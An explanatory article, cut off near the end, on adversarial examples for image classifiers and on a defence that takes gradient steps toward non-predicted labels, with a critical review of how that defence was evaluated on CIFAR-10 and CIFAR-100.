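# Counteracting adversarial perturbations with gradient steps toward labels the model did not predict

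## How a classifier's gradients are used to fool it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "frog" or "ship". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, computed to make the classifier give a wrong label while a person still sees the same object. A picture with such a change is called an attacked input or adversarial example, and a picture nobody has attacked is called a clean input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since proposed many defences. Some of these defences use the classifier's gradients, which attackers also use to compute perturbations, to alter each incoming picture just before classification in the hope of cancelling any perturbation.

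Most experiments on such defences use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories, or the related CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. A CIFAR image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers.

### Logits, loss and the input gradient

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per label, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

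$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for frog, ship and truck become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The predicted label is the one with the highest logit, whether or not it is correct.

The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is $L = -\log p_y$. It is small when the model gives that label a high probability and large when it gives a low one. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 for frog and 2.41 for truck. One can compute the loss for any label, not just the correct one, and both attackers and defenders make use of this.

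During training, the developer computes how the loss for the correct label changes with each of the model's parameters, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) explains that an attacker can use the same procedure to change the image instead. Given a picture of a banana, the developer adjusts the parameters to raise the banana score, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise, say, the cat score. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, handles both cases without any change to the code. In the attacker's case it produces the input gradient, which for a CIFAR image is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per colour value. These slopes give the direction in which the loss for a chosen label rises fastest. Moving the image in that direction is a step away from the label,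 and moving it the opposite way is a step toward the label.

### Many small changes, one large one

Karpathy's post uses a classifier with only ten inputs to show why changes too small to see can affect a classifier's output. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. It predicts class 1 if the total is positive and class 0 if it is negative. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.5 and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount, so every change increases the total.

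| | | | | | | | | | | | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | |
| Original input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Attacker's change | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +5 |

Each change adds 0.5 to the score, and ten of them add 5, which takes it from −3 to 2. The probability of class 1 goes from 5% to 88%. (Anything above 0.3 per input would have flipped the label, since the score had to climb by 3.)

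When a classifier has more inputs, a smaller change to each one can have the same effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$, each with the right sign, moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. If the toy classifier had 3,072 inputs with weights of the same size, a change of 0.0016 per input would be enough for the same jump of 5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that change is less than half of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

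The attack works because the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel one another, and with 3,072 equal weights they typically shift the score about 55 times less than the attacker's do. Consistent with this, networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random noise added still got 86% to 90% of attacked inputs wrong.

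### Building the attack

An attacker with no limits could replace the frog with a picture of a ship, so researchers set a perturbation budget. The usual budget caps the change to each colour value at $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually rescale this to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets a stored value of 100 end up anywhere between 92 and 108. This is the customary budget on CIFAR-10, though some experiments use 4/255, about 0.016. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes below 1/255, because a camera's rounding already discards them. A budget of 8/255 is well above rounding error, so it is justified on the looser ground that a person would still give the picture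 the same label.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which the same paper introduced, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\nabla_x L$ the input gradient. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every colour value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, as in the table above. For a two-class linear model no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network for CIFAR-10 they reached an error rate of 87%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97%. (Their budgets in these tests were larger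 than 8/255, and they had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images differently, so the figures do not compare directly with later ones.)

A deep network is not linear, and the slopes at the starting image may no longer hold at the far end of a large step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

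The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ clips any colour value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a value that starts at 100 and increases at every step reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Later steps can still lower it if the gradient changes sign.

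PGD became the default attack largely because of work by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at different points but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture covers ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but not models whose defences distort the gradients.

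Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which step away from the correct label. A targeted attack steps toward one wrong label that the attacker chooses, so its formula uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. According to Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs anything other than the correct label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the chosen label.

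### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas the common guess before 2014 had been that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Developers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and by this account the networks share the weakness of the ten-input classifier. When the team moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range. The account could also explain why a perturbation computed on one model often fools another, since models that learn the same task end up with similar weights.

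*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook by Petersen and Zech (2025), gives a modern version of the argument for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). These networks are exactly linear (plus a constant) within each of many small regions of the input space. In a two-class network, the sign of the output $\Phi(x)$ decides the label. A perturbation slightly longer than $|\Phi(x)| / \|\nabla \Phi(x)\|$ is enough to flip the label, provided it stays within the region around $x$ and the true class does not change along the way. The perturbation can therefore be smaller when the output is closer to zero or the gradient is steeper.

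The linear explanation assumes that a network behaves roughly linearly in the region around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by measuring how often a network's behaviour bends along a given line. Clean inputs and their FGSM counterparts lay in different linear regions, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more bends than random directions did. The paper argues that these results refute the assumption. Tanay and Griffin had already raised a different objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They argued that some linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples, and that those that do suffer from a different kind than deep networks. On their view, which the online essay *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* also sets out, adversarial examples arise because a decision boundary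 lies too close to the data, regardless of the number of pixels.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that linearity is the whole cause. They matter less to the practical claim that the input gradient is a good guide to where a small change will hurt, because FGSM works. The gradient is a worse guide to larger changes. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations agree less with the gradient at the starting image as they grow, and that some successful ones even pointed somewhat against it. A defence that takes its own gradient steps relies on the same local information, and it has to compute the gradient at a point the attacker chose.

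### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST counts an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, as a white-box attack.

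Papers on defences differ in what they mean by "white-box". *Improving Transformation-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples with First-order Perturbations* (Zhang and Xu, 2021), which proposed stepping toward labels the model did not predict, defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to the network's architecture and parameters, and leaves the defence out of the definition. Jung and Szyller include the defence mechanism in what the attacker knows. The difference matters because an attacker who meets only the first definition can compute a perturbation on the static model, meaning the classifier without its inference-time defence, and then try it on the defended one. This is a transferred attack, and it doesn't require the attacker to account for the defence.

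Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy is specific to the attack and its budget. A stronger attack can lower it but not raise it, so a high figure may be due to either a strong model or a weak attack.

Adversarial training, the standard defence and the usual yardstick for others, builds the attack into the training. For each training image the developer first looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that attacked image:

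$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network merely learns to recognise FGSM's narrow set of perturbations and stays defenceless against PGD, so they trained on PGD instead. Their CIFAR-10 model shows how much the score depends on the attack:

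| Attack (budget 8/255) | Model on which the attacker computed it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

Under seven steps of PGD, the model's accuracy is 50% or 86%, depending only on which network the attacker used to compute the gradients. The 86% result alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, where the same kind of network reaches 95.2% after ordinary training, and it takes much longer because an attack must be computed for every training image.

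### What the defender does not know

Much of the appeal of inference-time defences is that they avoid this burden. They leave the trained model unchanged and alter the input, or the way the model processes it, at the moment of use. Their disadvantage is that they lack the correct label, $y$, which appears in every formula above. The attacker knows $y$ because anyone can see that the picture shows a frog, and the developer has it during training, but a deployed model receives new pictures without labels. One step toward the correct label might undo the attack, but a defender who already knew that label would not need a classifier.

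The defender has only the predicted label and the other logits. The predicted label is usually correct on a clean input, where the defence should keep it, and usually wrong on an attacked input, where the defence should change it. The defender does not know which kind of input it has, and Zhang and Xu write their method for an input that may be either. Because the defender must apply the same rule to both, a step away from the predicted label that corrects the prediction for an attacked image of a frog also pushes a clean image of a frog toward a wrong label.

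## Stepping toward non-predicted labels: the method and the case for it

A defender who doesn't know the correct label can still alter the input, hoping to damage the attacker's perturbation more than the picture. Early defences of this kind altered the input at random. In a method first posted in March 2021 and revised in January 2024, Zhang and Xu replaced most of the randomness with gradient steps toward labels drawn from the classifier's list. They presented these steps as an addition to the random defences and compared them with those defences.

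### Random changes to the input

The simplest random change is noise. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added noise to attacked images and recorded which label the classifier returned. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the attacker's perturbation before the classifier completely stopped returning the wrong label, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel one another.

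Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, changed the geometry of the image instead. Their defence resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. This allows 12,528 versions of each image. They reasoned that a many-step attack overfits the particular network, so its perturbation should stop working once the pixels shift. They tested the defence on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, using only those their networks already classified correctly. A strong many-step attack cut one network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, and resizing and padding restored it to 96.9%. Against the largest FGSM perturbations, the defence only raised accuracy from 33.0% to 52.4%, which fits their reasoning, since a single step has less opportunity to overfit.

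*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) took 30 random crops of each image, scaled them back to full size and averaged the network's predictions. This method classified 40% to 60% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, with an upper limit of 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images. The attackers in this test did not know about the cropping, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) soon circumvented it.

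### Blending with images of other labels

The closest forerunner of Zhang and Xu's method blends the input with a second picture. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, feed the classifier

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_s$$

where $x_s$ is a clean image and $\lambda$ a fixed share between 0 and 1. They repeat this with 30 different clean images and average the predictions. If the input contains a perturbation $\delta$, the blend contains only $\lambda\delta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4/255, and it now sits on a picture for which the attacker did not compute it.

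Blending helps only if the classifier, given a half-frog, half-ship picture, assigns half its probability to each label. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) trains a network on such blends, with the labels blended in the same proportion, which encourages it to behave linearly between training examples. Under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, mixup inference reached 26.1% accuracy on a network trained with mixup but only 7.4% on an ordinarily trained one.

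In one version of Pang and colleagues' method, the clean images all have the predicted label. In another, which they call MI-OL, the images have only other labels. Zhang and Xu used MI-OL as a baseline.

Suppose MI-OL is applied to an ideally linear network with ten labels and $\lambda = 0.5$. For a clean frog, the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.5 and each of the nine other labels about 0.056, so "frog" still has the highest probability. In general, the correct label remains the most likely as long as $\lambda$ is larger than one divided by the number of labels. If an attacker has made the network call the frog a ship, the clean images mixed into the input add nothing to "ship" because none of them shows one, but one in nine shows a frog and adds to the correct label. Moving an input toward labels the model did not predict therefore lowers confidence somewhat when the input is clean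 and helps when it is attacked. Real networks only approximate this, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, because mixup training encourages linearity without guaranteeing it.

### The algorithm

Zhang and Xu also move the input toward other labels, but they use the classifier's own gradients and need no other images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ labels $l_1, \dots, l_N$ at random.
2. For each label, compute the input gradient at $x$ and take one signed step toward the label: $\eta_i = -\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, l_i))$.
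3. Add up the $N$ steps and clamp each colour value of the sum to between $-\mu$ and $\mu$.
4. Add the result, the defensive perturbation, to the input, and clip the colour values to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Classify the altered input.

In one line, with $\Pi_\mu$ for the clamp, the classifier receives

$$\tilde{x} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x + \Pi_\mu\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i\right)\right)$$

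Each $\eta_i$ is a one-step targeted attack that the defender carries out on the incoming image. All $N$ gradients start from the same image, so the defender can compute them in parallel. The method does not require retraining the model.

The standard settings are $N = 9$ labels, a step size $\alpha$ of 4/255 and a clamp $\mu$ of 8/255. If five of the nine steps raise a colour value and four lower it, the sum is +4/255. If six raise it and three lower it, the sum is +12/255, which the clamp cuts to 8/255. So unless a slope is exactly zero, every colour value moves by 4/255 or 8/255 in the direction most of the steps take. Zhang and Xu write that the defensive perturbation should be small, since a large one would be a new adversarial perturbation, but their clamp equals the full budget they give the attacker.

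They describe the method as using perturbations for non-predicted labels, but the algorithm does not exclude the predicted label from the draw. They do not specify whether a label can be drawn twice. If it cannot, nine draws on CIFAR-10 include the predicted label 90% of the time. If it can, they include it at least once 61% of the time. Either way, the predicted label accounts for an average of 0.9 of the nine steps. On an attacked input, a step toward the predicted label pushes in the wrong direction, though the other steps can outweigh it. The problem nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, where nine different labels include the predicted one only 9% of the time.

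Excluding the predicted label would be a trivial change to the code. On CIFAR-10, it would also remove the randomness, because choosing nine different non-predicted labels would always select all of them.

The method doesn't favor the correct label either, which also accounts for 0.9 of the nine steps on average. About seven of the nine go toward labels that are neither predicted nor correct. If the model classifies an attacked image of a frog as a ship, for example, these are steps toward cat, truck, horse and so on. So if the method works, aiming at the correct label can't be the main reason.

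### The argument from overfitting

Zhang and Xu started from the observation that, on the attacked images they show as examples, a single step toward another label lowered the probability of the wrong prediction and generally raised that of the correct label. They attribute this to overfitting. A deep network has many parameters, and an attack like PGD can fit its perturbation very closely to one input. A perturbation that depends on such a close fit should fail when it is displaced. Xie and colleagues had made nearly the same argument, but thought the perturbation overfits the network rather than the input.

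Overfitting alone would justify moving the input in any direction, even a random one. To argue that gradients work better, Zhang and Xu rely on the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. In such a network, a defender who uses the gradient can shift the score as much as an attacker can with changes of the same size. In the ten-input classifier from Karpathy's post, changing every input by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score moves it from 2 back to −3. Random changes of the same size typically shift the score by about 1.6, up as often as down.

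These two arguments do not fit together well. In a linear model, the best perturbation depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input and cannot overfit to one. Overfitting requires a network whose gradients change between inputs, and the more they change, the less reason there is to trust a step computed at the attacked image. Both arguments could still hold in part if networks are linear enough for one step to work but curved enough for a long attack to overfit. Zhang and Xu neither derive nor measure this. They remark that adversarial vulnerability is hard to understand theoretically, and their case rests on the experiments.

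### The test

Zhang and Xu trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, in two ways on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One model had only mixup training and hardly resists attacks. The other had interpolated adversarial training, which Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed in *Interpolated Adversarial Training* to reduce how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. At each update, this method computes the loss on blends of clean images and on blends of attacked images, and trains on the average of the two. In that paper's CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training raised the error rate on clean images from 4.43% to 12.32%, while the interpolated version raised it only to 6.45%.

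The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, run for 10, 50 or 200 steps in both untargeted and targeted form. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the untargeted attack.

| Defence | Mixup model, 10 steps | Mixup model, 200 steps | Adversarially trained model, 10 steps | Adversarially trained model, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.1 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
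| Gaussian noise | 13.5 | 8.8 | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| Random rotation | 21.8 | 18.2 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient steps | 26.5 | 31.7 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Resizing and padding | 23.0 | 19.1 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Resizing and padding, with gradient steps | 35.5 | 41.3 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Cropping and rescaling | 31.2 | 28.3 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| Cropping and rescaling, with gradient steps | 50.5 | 56.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| Mixup inference | 26.1 | 18.3 | 64.5 | 63.3 |
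| Mixup inference, with gradient steps | 38.8 | 41.5 | 68.6 | 68.8 |

On the mixup model, gradient steps alone raise robust accuracy from 3.6% to 26.5% against the 10-step attack and from 3.1% to 31.7% against the 200-step attack. Adding them to Guo and colleagues' cropping roughly doubles its accuracy against the 200-step attack, from 28.3% to 56.2%. Longer attacks reduce the accuracy of every random defence in the table, while accuracy with gradient steps mostly holds or rises. Zhang and Xu take this as a sign that long attacks overfit.

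The gains are even larger against targeted attacks on the mixup model. These attacks reduce the undefended model's accuracy to at most 1%, and gradient steps alone raise it to 55.3% at 10 steps and 63.1% at 200. Adding cropping raises these figures to 74.1% and 79.8%.

On CIFAR-100 the method recovers less accuracy. For the mixup model under the untargeted attack, gradient steps alone raise accuracy from 5.5% to 9.2% at 10 steps and from 5.2% to 14.3% at 200. Combining them with cropping again works much better than either alone, reaching 32.9% at 200 steps, compared with 10.5% for cropping alone.

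### How comparable the figures are

Every row in the table that doesn't use gradient steps matches the results that Pang and colleagues published, to the decimal. Zhang and Xu note that those results come from 1,000 randomly chosen test images, whereas they ran their own method on all 10,000. With 1,000 images, chance can shift a figure by about three percentage points in either direction, which matters for the smaller differences but hardly for a gain of 28 points.

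Each team also trained its own networks. Zhang and Xu say they followed the earlier setup, but they trained the mixup model with an initial learning rate of 0.1, whereas Pang and colleagues used 0.01. The figures before and after the defence therefore probably describe two different networks.

When Zhang and Xu added gradient steps to a random defence, they sometimes changed the random defence as well. On the CIFAR-10 mixup model, Pang and colleagues ran resizing and padding with crops of 16 to 24 pixels a side. Zhang and Xu's combined version used crops of 22 to 30 pixels, which keep more of the picture, so some of its gain may come from the gentler cropping. The rise from 28.3% to 56.2% is not affected, because both versions used crops of 22 to 30 pixels.

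Clean accuracy is a bigger problem. Pang and colleagues tuned the random defences to reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount, so each left the CIFAR-10 mixup model with 82% to 84%. Gradient steps toward the drawn labels leave it with 61.2%. A defence that is allowed to lose that much clean accuracy can gain more on attacked inputs, and nobody knows how noise or cropping would have scored if they had been allowed to lose as much.

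### Does the gradient matter, or would any disturbance do?

The most direct check of Zhang and Xu's argument is a comparison with noise. Pang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10/255, to the inputs of the CIFAR-10 mixup model. That is more than the 8/255 by which gradient steps can change a colour value. Yet noise reached 13.5%, compared with 26.5% for gradient steps, so the direction of the change clearly matters on this model.

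Zhang and Xu also compared what different methods contribute on top of cropping. These are the results for the mixup models under the targeted attack with 200 steps, in per cent:

| Added to cropping and rescaling | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.9 | 26.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 63.3 | 29.0 |
| Random rotation | 63.2 | 35.1 |
| Resizing and padding | 58.2 | 33.7 |
| Mixup inference | 65.1 | 35.7 |
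| Gradient steps | 79.8 | 51.7 |

On CIFAR-10, plain noise adds 14 points, compared with 31 for gradient steps, so a defender can get nearly half of the gain without computing gradients. On CIFAR-100, noise adds only 3 points, compared with 26, so the gradients account for most of the gain. A control with random signs and exactly the same size as the defensive perturbation would make the comparison cleaner, but Zhang and Xu did not include one.

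The advantage over noise shrinks on the adversarially trained models and sometimes vanishes. Under targeted attacks of 10, 50 and 200 steps on CIFAR-10, gradient steps alone reach 68.0%, 69.1% and 68.9%, and noise reaches 70.1%, 69.1% and 69.0%. Under the untargeted 10-step attack on CIFAR-100, both reach 32.6% and rotation reaches 34.5%. (The noise on these models was stronger, with a standard deviation of about 19/255 on CIFAR-10.) Zhang and Xu do not discuss these ties. They fit poorly with the claim that gradients undo a perturbation more directly than random changes do, unless adversarial training makes the gradients less useful to a defender.

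In a few combinations, the steps don't help or they lower accuracy. Adding them to mixup inference on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model lowers accuracy under targeted attacks of all three lengths, for instance from 75.3% to 72.4% under 10-step attacks. On the mixup model, the same addition lowers accuracy from 55.6% to 55.3% under 10-step attacks but raises it by 12 points under 200-step attacks. Adding the steps to cropping on the adversarially trained model changes accuracy under targeted attacks by −0.6 to +1.2 points, which is within chance variation.

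Zhang and Xu suggest that mixup inference gains less than the other defences because blending shrinks the defensive perturbation along with the attacker's. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a defensive perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4/255 before it reaches the classifier. This would explain a small gain but not a loss.

### Step size, number of labels and number of steps

Zhang and Xu varied their settings against the ten-step attack. Under untargeted attacks, robust accuracy rises on both datasets as the step size grows from 1/255 to 8/255. Under targeted attacks, it rises up to 4/255 and then levels off or falls. Their standard setting of 4/255 is a compromise between the two kinds of attack.

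The step size also affects how much the margin of the vote matters. With nine labels and steps of 1/255, a colour value moves in proportion to the margin, so a five-to-four split moves it by 1/255 and a seven-to-two split by 5/255. With steps of 8/255, even a five-to-four split moves it by the full 8/255.

Drawing more labels also helps, up to nine. The CIFAR-10 test stops there because the dataset has only ten labels, while on CIFAR-100 accuracy levels off or drops beyond nine. It is hard to tell why more labels help, because their number also affects the size of the defensive perturbation. One label at the standard step size moves every colour value by 4/255, while nine labels move many values by 8/255. Some of the improvement may come from the larger perturbation, since larger steps also helped against untargeted attacks in the step-size test.

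Replacing one large step with many small ones helps attackers but apparently not defenders. When Zhang and Xu computed the defensive perturbation in several steps, robust accuracy fell. They suggest that a multi-step perturbation has adversarial effects of its own. This is plausible, since enough well-aimed steps toward "truck" will make the model classify the image as a truck. A single, less precise step lowers the predicted label's score without changing the image enough for another label to replace it.

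In one case, targeted attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, Zhang and Xu stepped away from the drawn labels instead of toward them. They still stepped toward the labels for untargeted attacks on the same model, so its CIFAR-100 figures combine two versions of the defence, each matched to its attack. A deployed defender could not make that choice, because it would not know whether an incoming image contains a targeted perturbation, an untargeted one or none. Zhang and Xu attribute the need for the reversal to adversarial training, which they say behaves unstably across datasets.

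### Who computed the attack, and on what

Zhang and Xu describe all their attacks as white-box, but their definition of the term leaves out the defence. Their PGD formula uses only the network's gradient, and they describe no attack that accounts for the drawn labels, the defensive steps or the clamp. So every robust accuracy they report for their method comes from an attack transferred from the static model.

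Earlier work had gone further in testing attackers who knew about the defence. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the resizing and padding and computed perturbations through one or several fixed patterns of it. Pang and colleagues' main tables cover "oblivious" attackers, who don't know about the defence, but they also ran a separate adaptive attack. At each PGD step, they sampled several clean images, computed the gradient through each blend and averaged the results. Mixup inference still improved on the undefended models in that test, although a later attack broke it.

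The omission matters most for Zhang and Xu's suggestion that adversarial training could become unnecessary, a prospect they call promising. They note that the mixup model with cropping and gradient steps reaches 56.2% under the 200-step untargeted attack, while the adversarially trained model without any inference-time defence reaches 42.5%. But the attacker computed the perturbations for the mixup model on a system without the cropping or the steps, while the adversarially trained model faced perturbations computed on the exact system being tested. Results from Mądry and colleagues showed that this difference alone can make a model look far more robust than it is.

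## When the step raises the correct label and when it does not

Most of the steps in Zhang and Xu's method aim at labels that are neither predicted nor correct. It is not obvious why a step toward "truck" should help a model recognise a frog, and Zhang and Xu give no derivation. The algebra below comes from the softmax formula rather than from their paper, and the worked example uses invented numbers.

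### The direction of a single step

The loss for a label $j$ is $L_j = -z_j + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Let $g_k$ be the input gradient of logit $k$, that is, the direction in which this logit rises fastest. A step toward $j$ goes against the gradient of $L_j$, so its direction is

$$d_j = -\nabla_x L_j = g_j - \sum_k p_k\, g_k$$

The sum is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the labels' probabilities. If an attack has made the model nearly certain of a wrong label $a$, this average is almost equal to $g_a$, and

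$$d_j \approx g_j - g_a$$

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) find the same kind of difference when they analyze the attack in *The Odds are Odd*. They take the gradient with respect to the features in the network's last layer instead of the pixels. When one label dominates, this gradient reduces to the difference between two labels' weights.

So every step contains $-g_a$, whatever its target label, which is why a step toward an unrelated label can help. A small step $d$ changes logit $k$ by $g_k \cdot d$, the sum over the image of each slope times the change in its colour value. A step along $g_j - g_a$ therefore closes the gap between logits $a$ and $j$ at the rate $\|g_j - g_a\|^2$, which cannot be negative. Logit $a$ also falls if the two gradients have the same length but different directions.

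The step is not guaranteed to raise the logit of the correct label $y$. That logit changes by $g_y \cdot g_j - g_y \cdot g_a$, so it rises only if $g_y$ has a larger dot product with $g_j$ than with $g_a$.

A single logit gradient can be misleading. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit can change all the $g_k$ arbitrarily without changing the loss or its gradient. Whether $y$ gains on another label $o$ depends on $(g_y - g_o) \cdot d$, where anything the two gradients share cancels.

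### An example with four labels

Suppose an attacked image has a logit of 6 for the wrong label $a$, −1 for the correct label $y$, and 0 for each of two other labels. All four gradients have length one. The defender steps toward the three non-predicted labels and averages the steps, which moves the image in the direction

$$d = \tfrac{1}{3}(g_y + g_1 + g_2) - g_a$$

by a distance factor $s$. The table assumes that the logits change in straight lines.

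| Case | Logit $a$ | Logit $y$ | Each other logit | Probability of $y$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0.09% | $a$ |
| Unrelated gradients, $s = 3$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3.8% | $a$ |
| Unrelated gradients, $s = 6$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 14.7% | The other two |
| $g_y$ opposed to $g_a$, $s = 3$ | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1 | 43.3% | $y$ |

In the rows with unrelated gradients, all four gradients are orthogonal, so raising one logit does not change the others. The step lowers logit $a$ by $s$ and raises each of the others by $s/3$. The correct label therefore starts one point behind the two bystanders and stays there. The bystanders catch up with $a$ at $s = 4.5$, and beyond that the defence replaces one wrong answer with another. The probability of the correct label still grows 160-fold by $s = 6$, so a defender who looked only at that probability would think the method was working.

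In the last row, $g_y \cdot g_a = -0.8$, so a small step along $-g_a$ lowers $a$ and raises $y$. The correct label passes the bystanders at $s = 1.25$ and passes the wrong label just before $s = 3$.

There is some reason to expect this favourable case on attacked inputs. In a linear model, the distance from a clean image to the boundary with label $k$ is $(z_y - z_k)/\|g_y - g_k\|$. The boundary is therefore closer for a label whose gradient differs a lot from that of $y$, and an untargeted attack will tend to end up at such a label. This is only a tendency, because a boundary can also be close when the label already had a high logit.

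The example also suggests a reason to draw several labels besides the larger perturbation this produces. If the defender steps only toward the first bystander in the favourable case, that label ties with $a$ at $s = 3$, where both are at 3 and $y$ is only at 1.4. Averaging keeps all of $-g_a$ but splits the upward push among the non-predicted labels, so no single bystander gets much of it.

The starting rank of $y$ also matters, and it depends on the kind of attack. An untargeted attack steps away from $y$, in the direction $\sum_k p_k g_k - g_y$. The $-g_y$ term keeps its full size even when the probability of $y$ is close to zero, so a long attack can push the correct label below all the others. A targeted attack moves in the direction $g_a - \sum_k p_k g_k$, which lowers the remaining labels in proportion to their probability. Once $y$ is no longer the runner-up, it is no longer the label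 lowered most, so it should be easier to recover after a targeted attack. This fits the results on the CIFAR-10 mixup model, where Zhang and Xu's steps alone reached 63.1% under the 200-step targeted attack and 31.7% under the untargeted one.

### Signs and curvature

Zhang and Xu do not use the gradient itself. They keep only its signs, and this changes the algebra in two ways.

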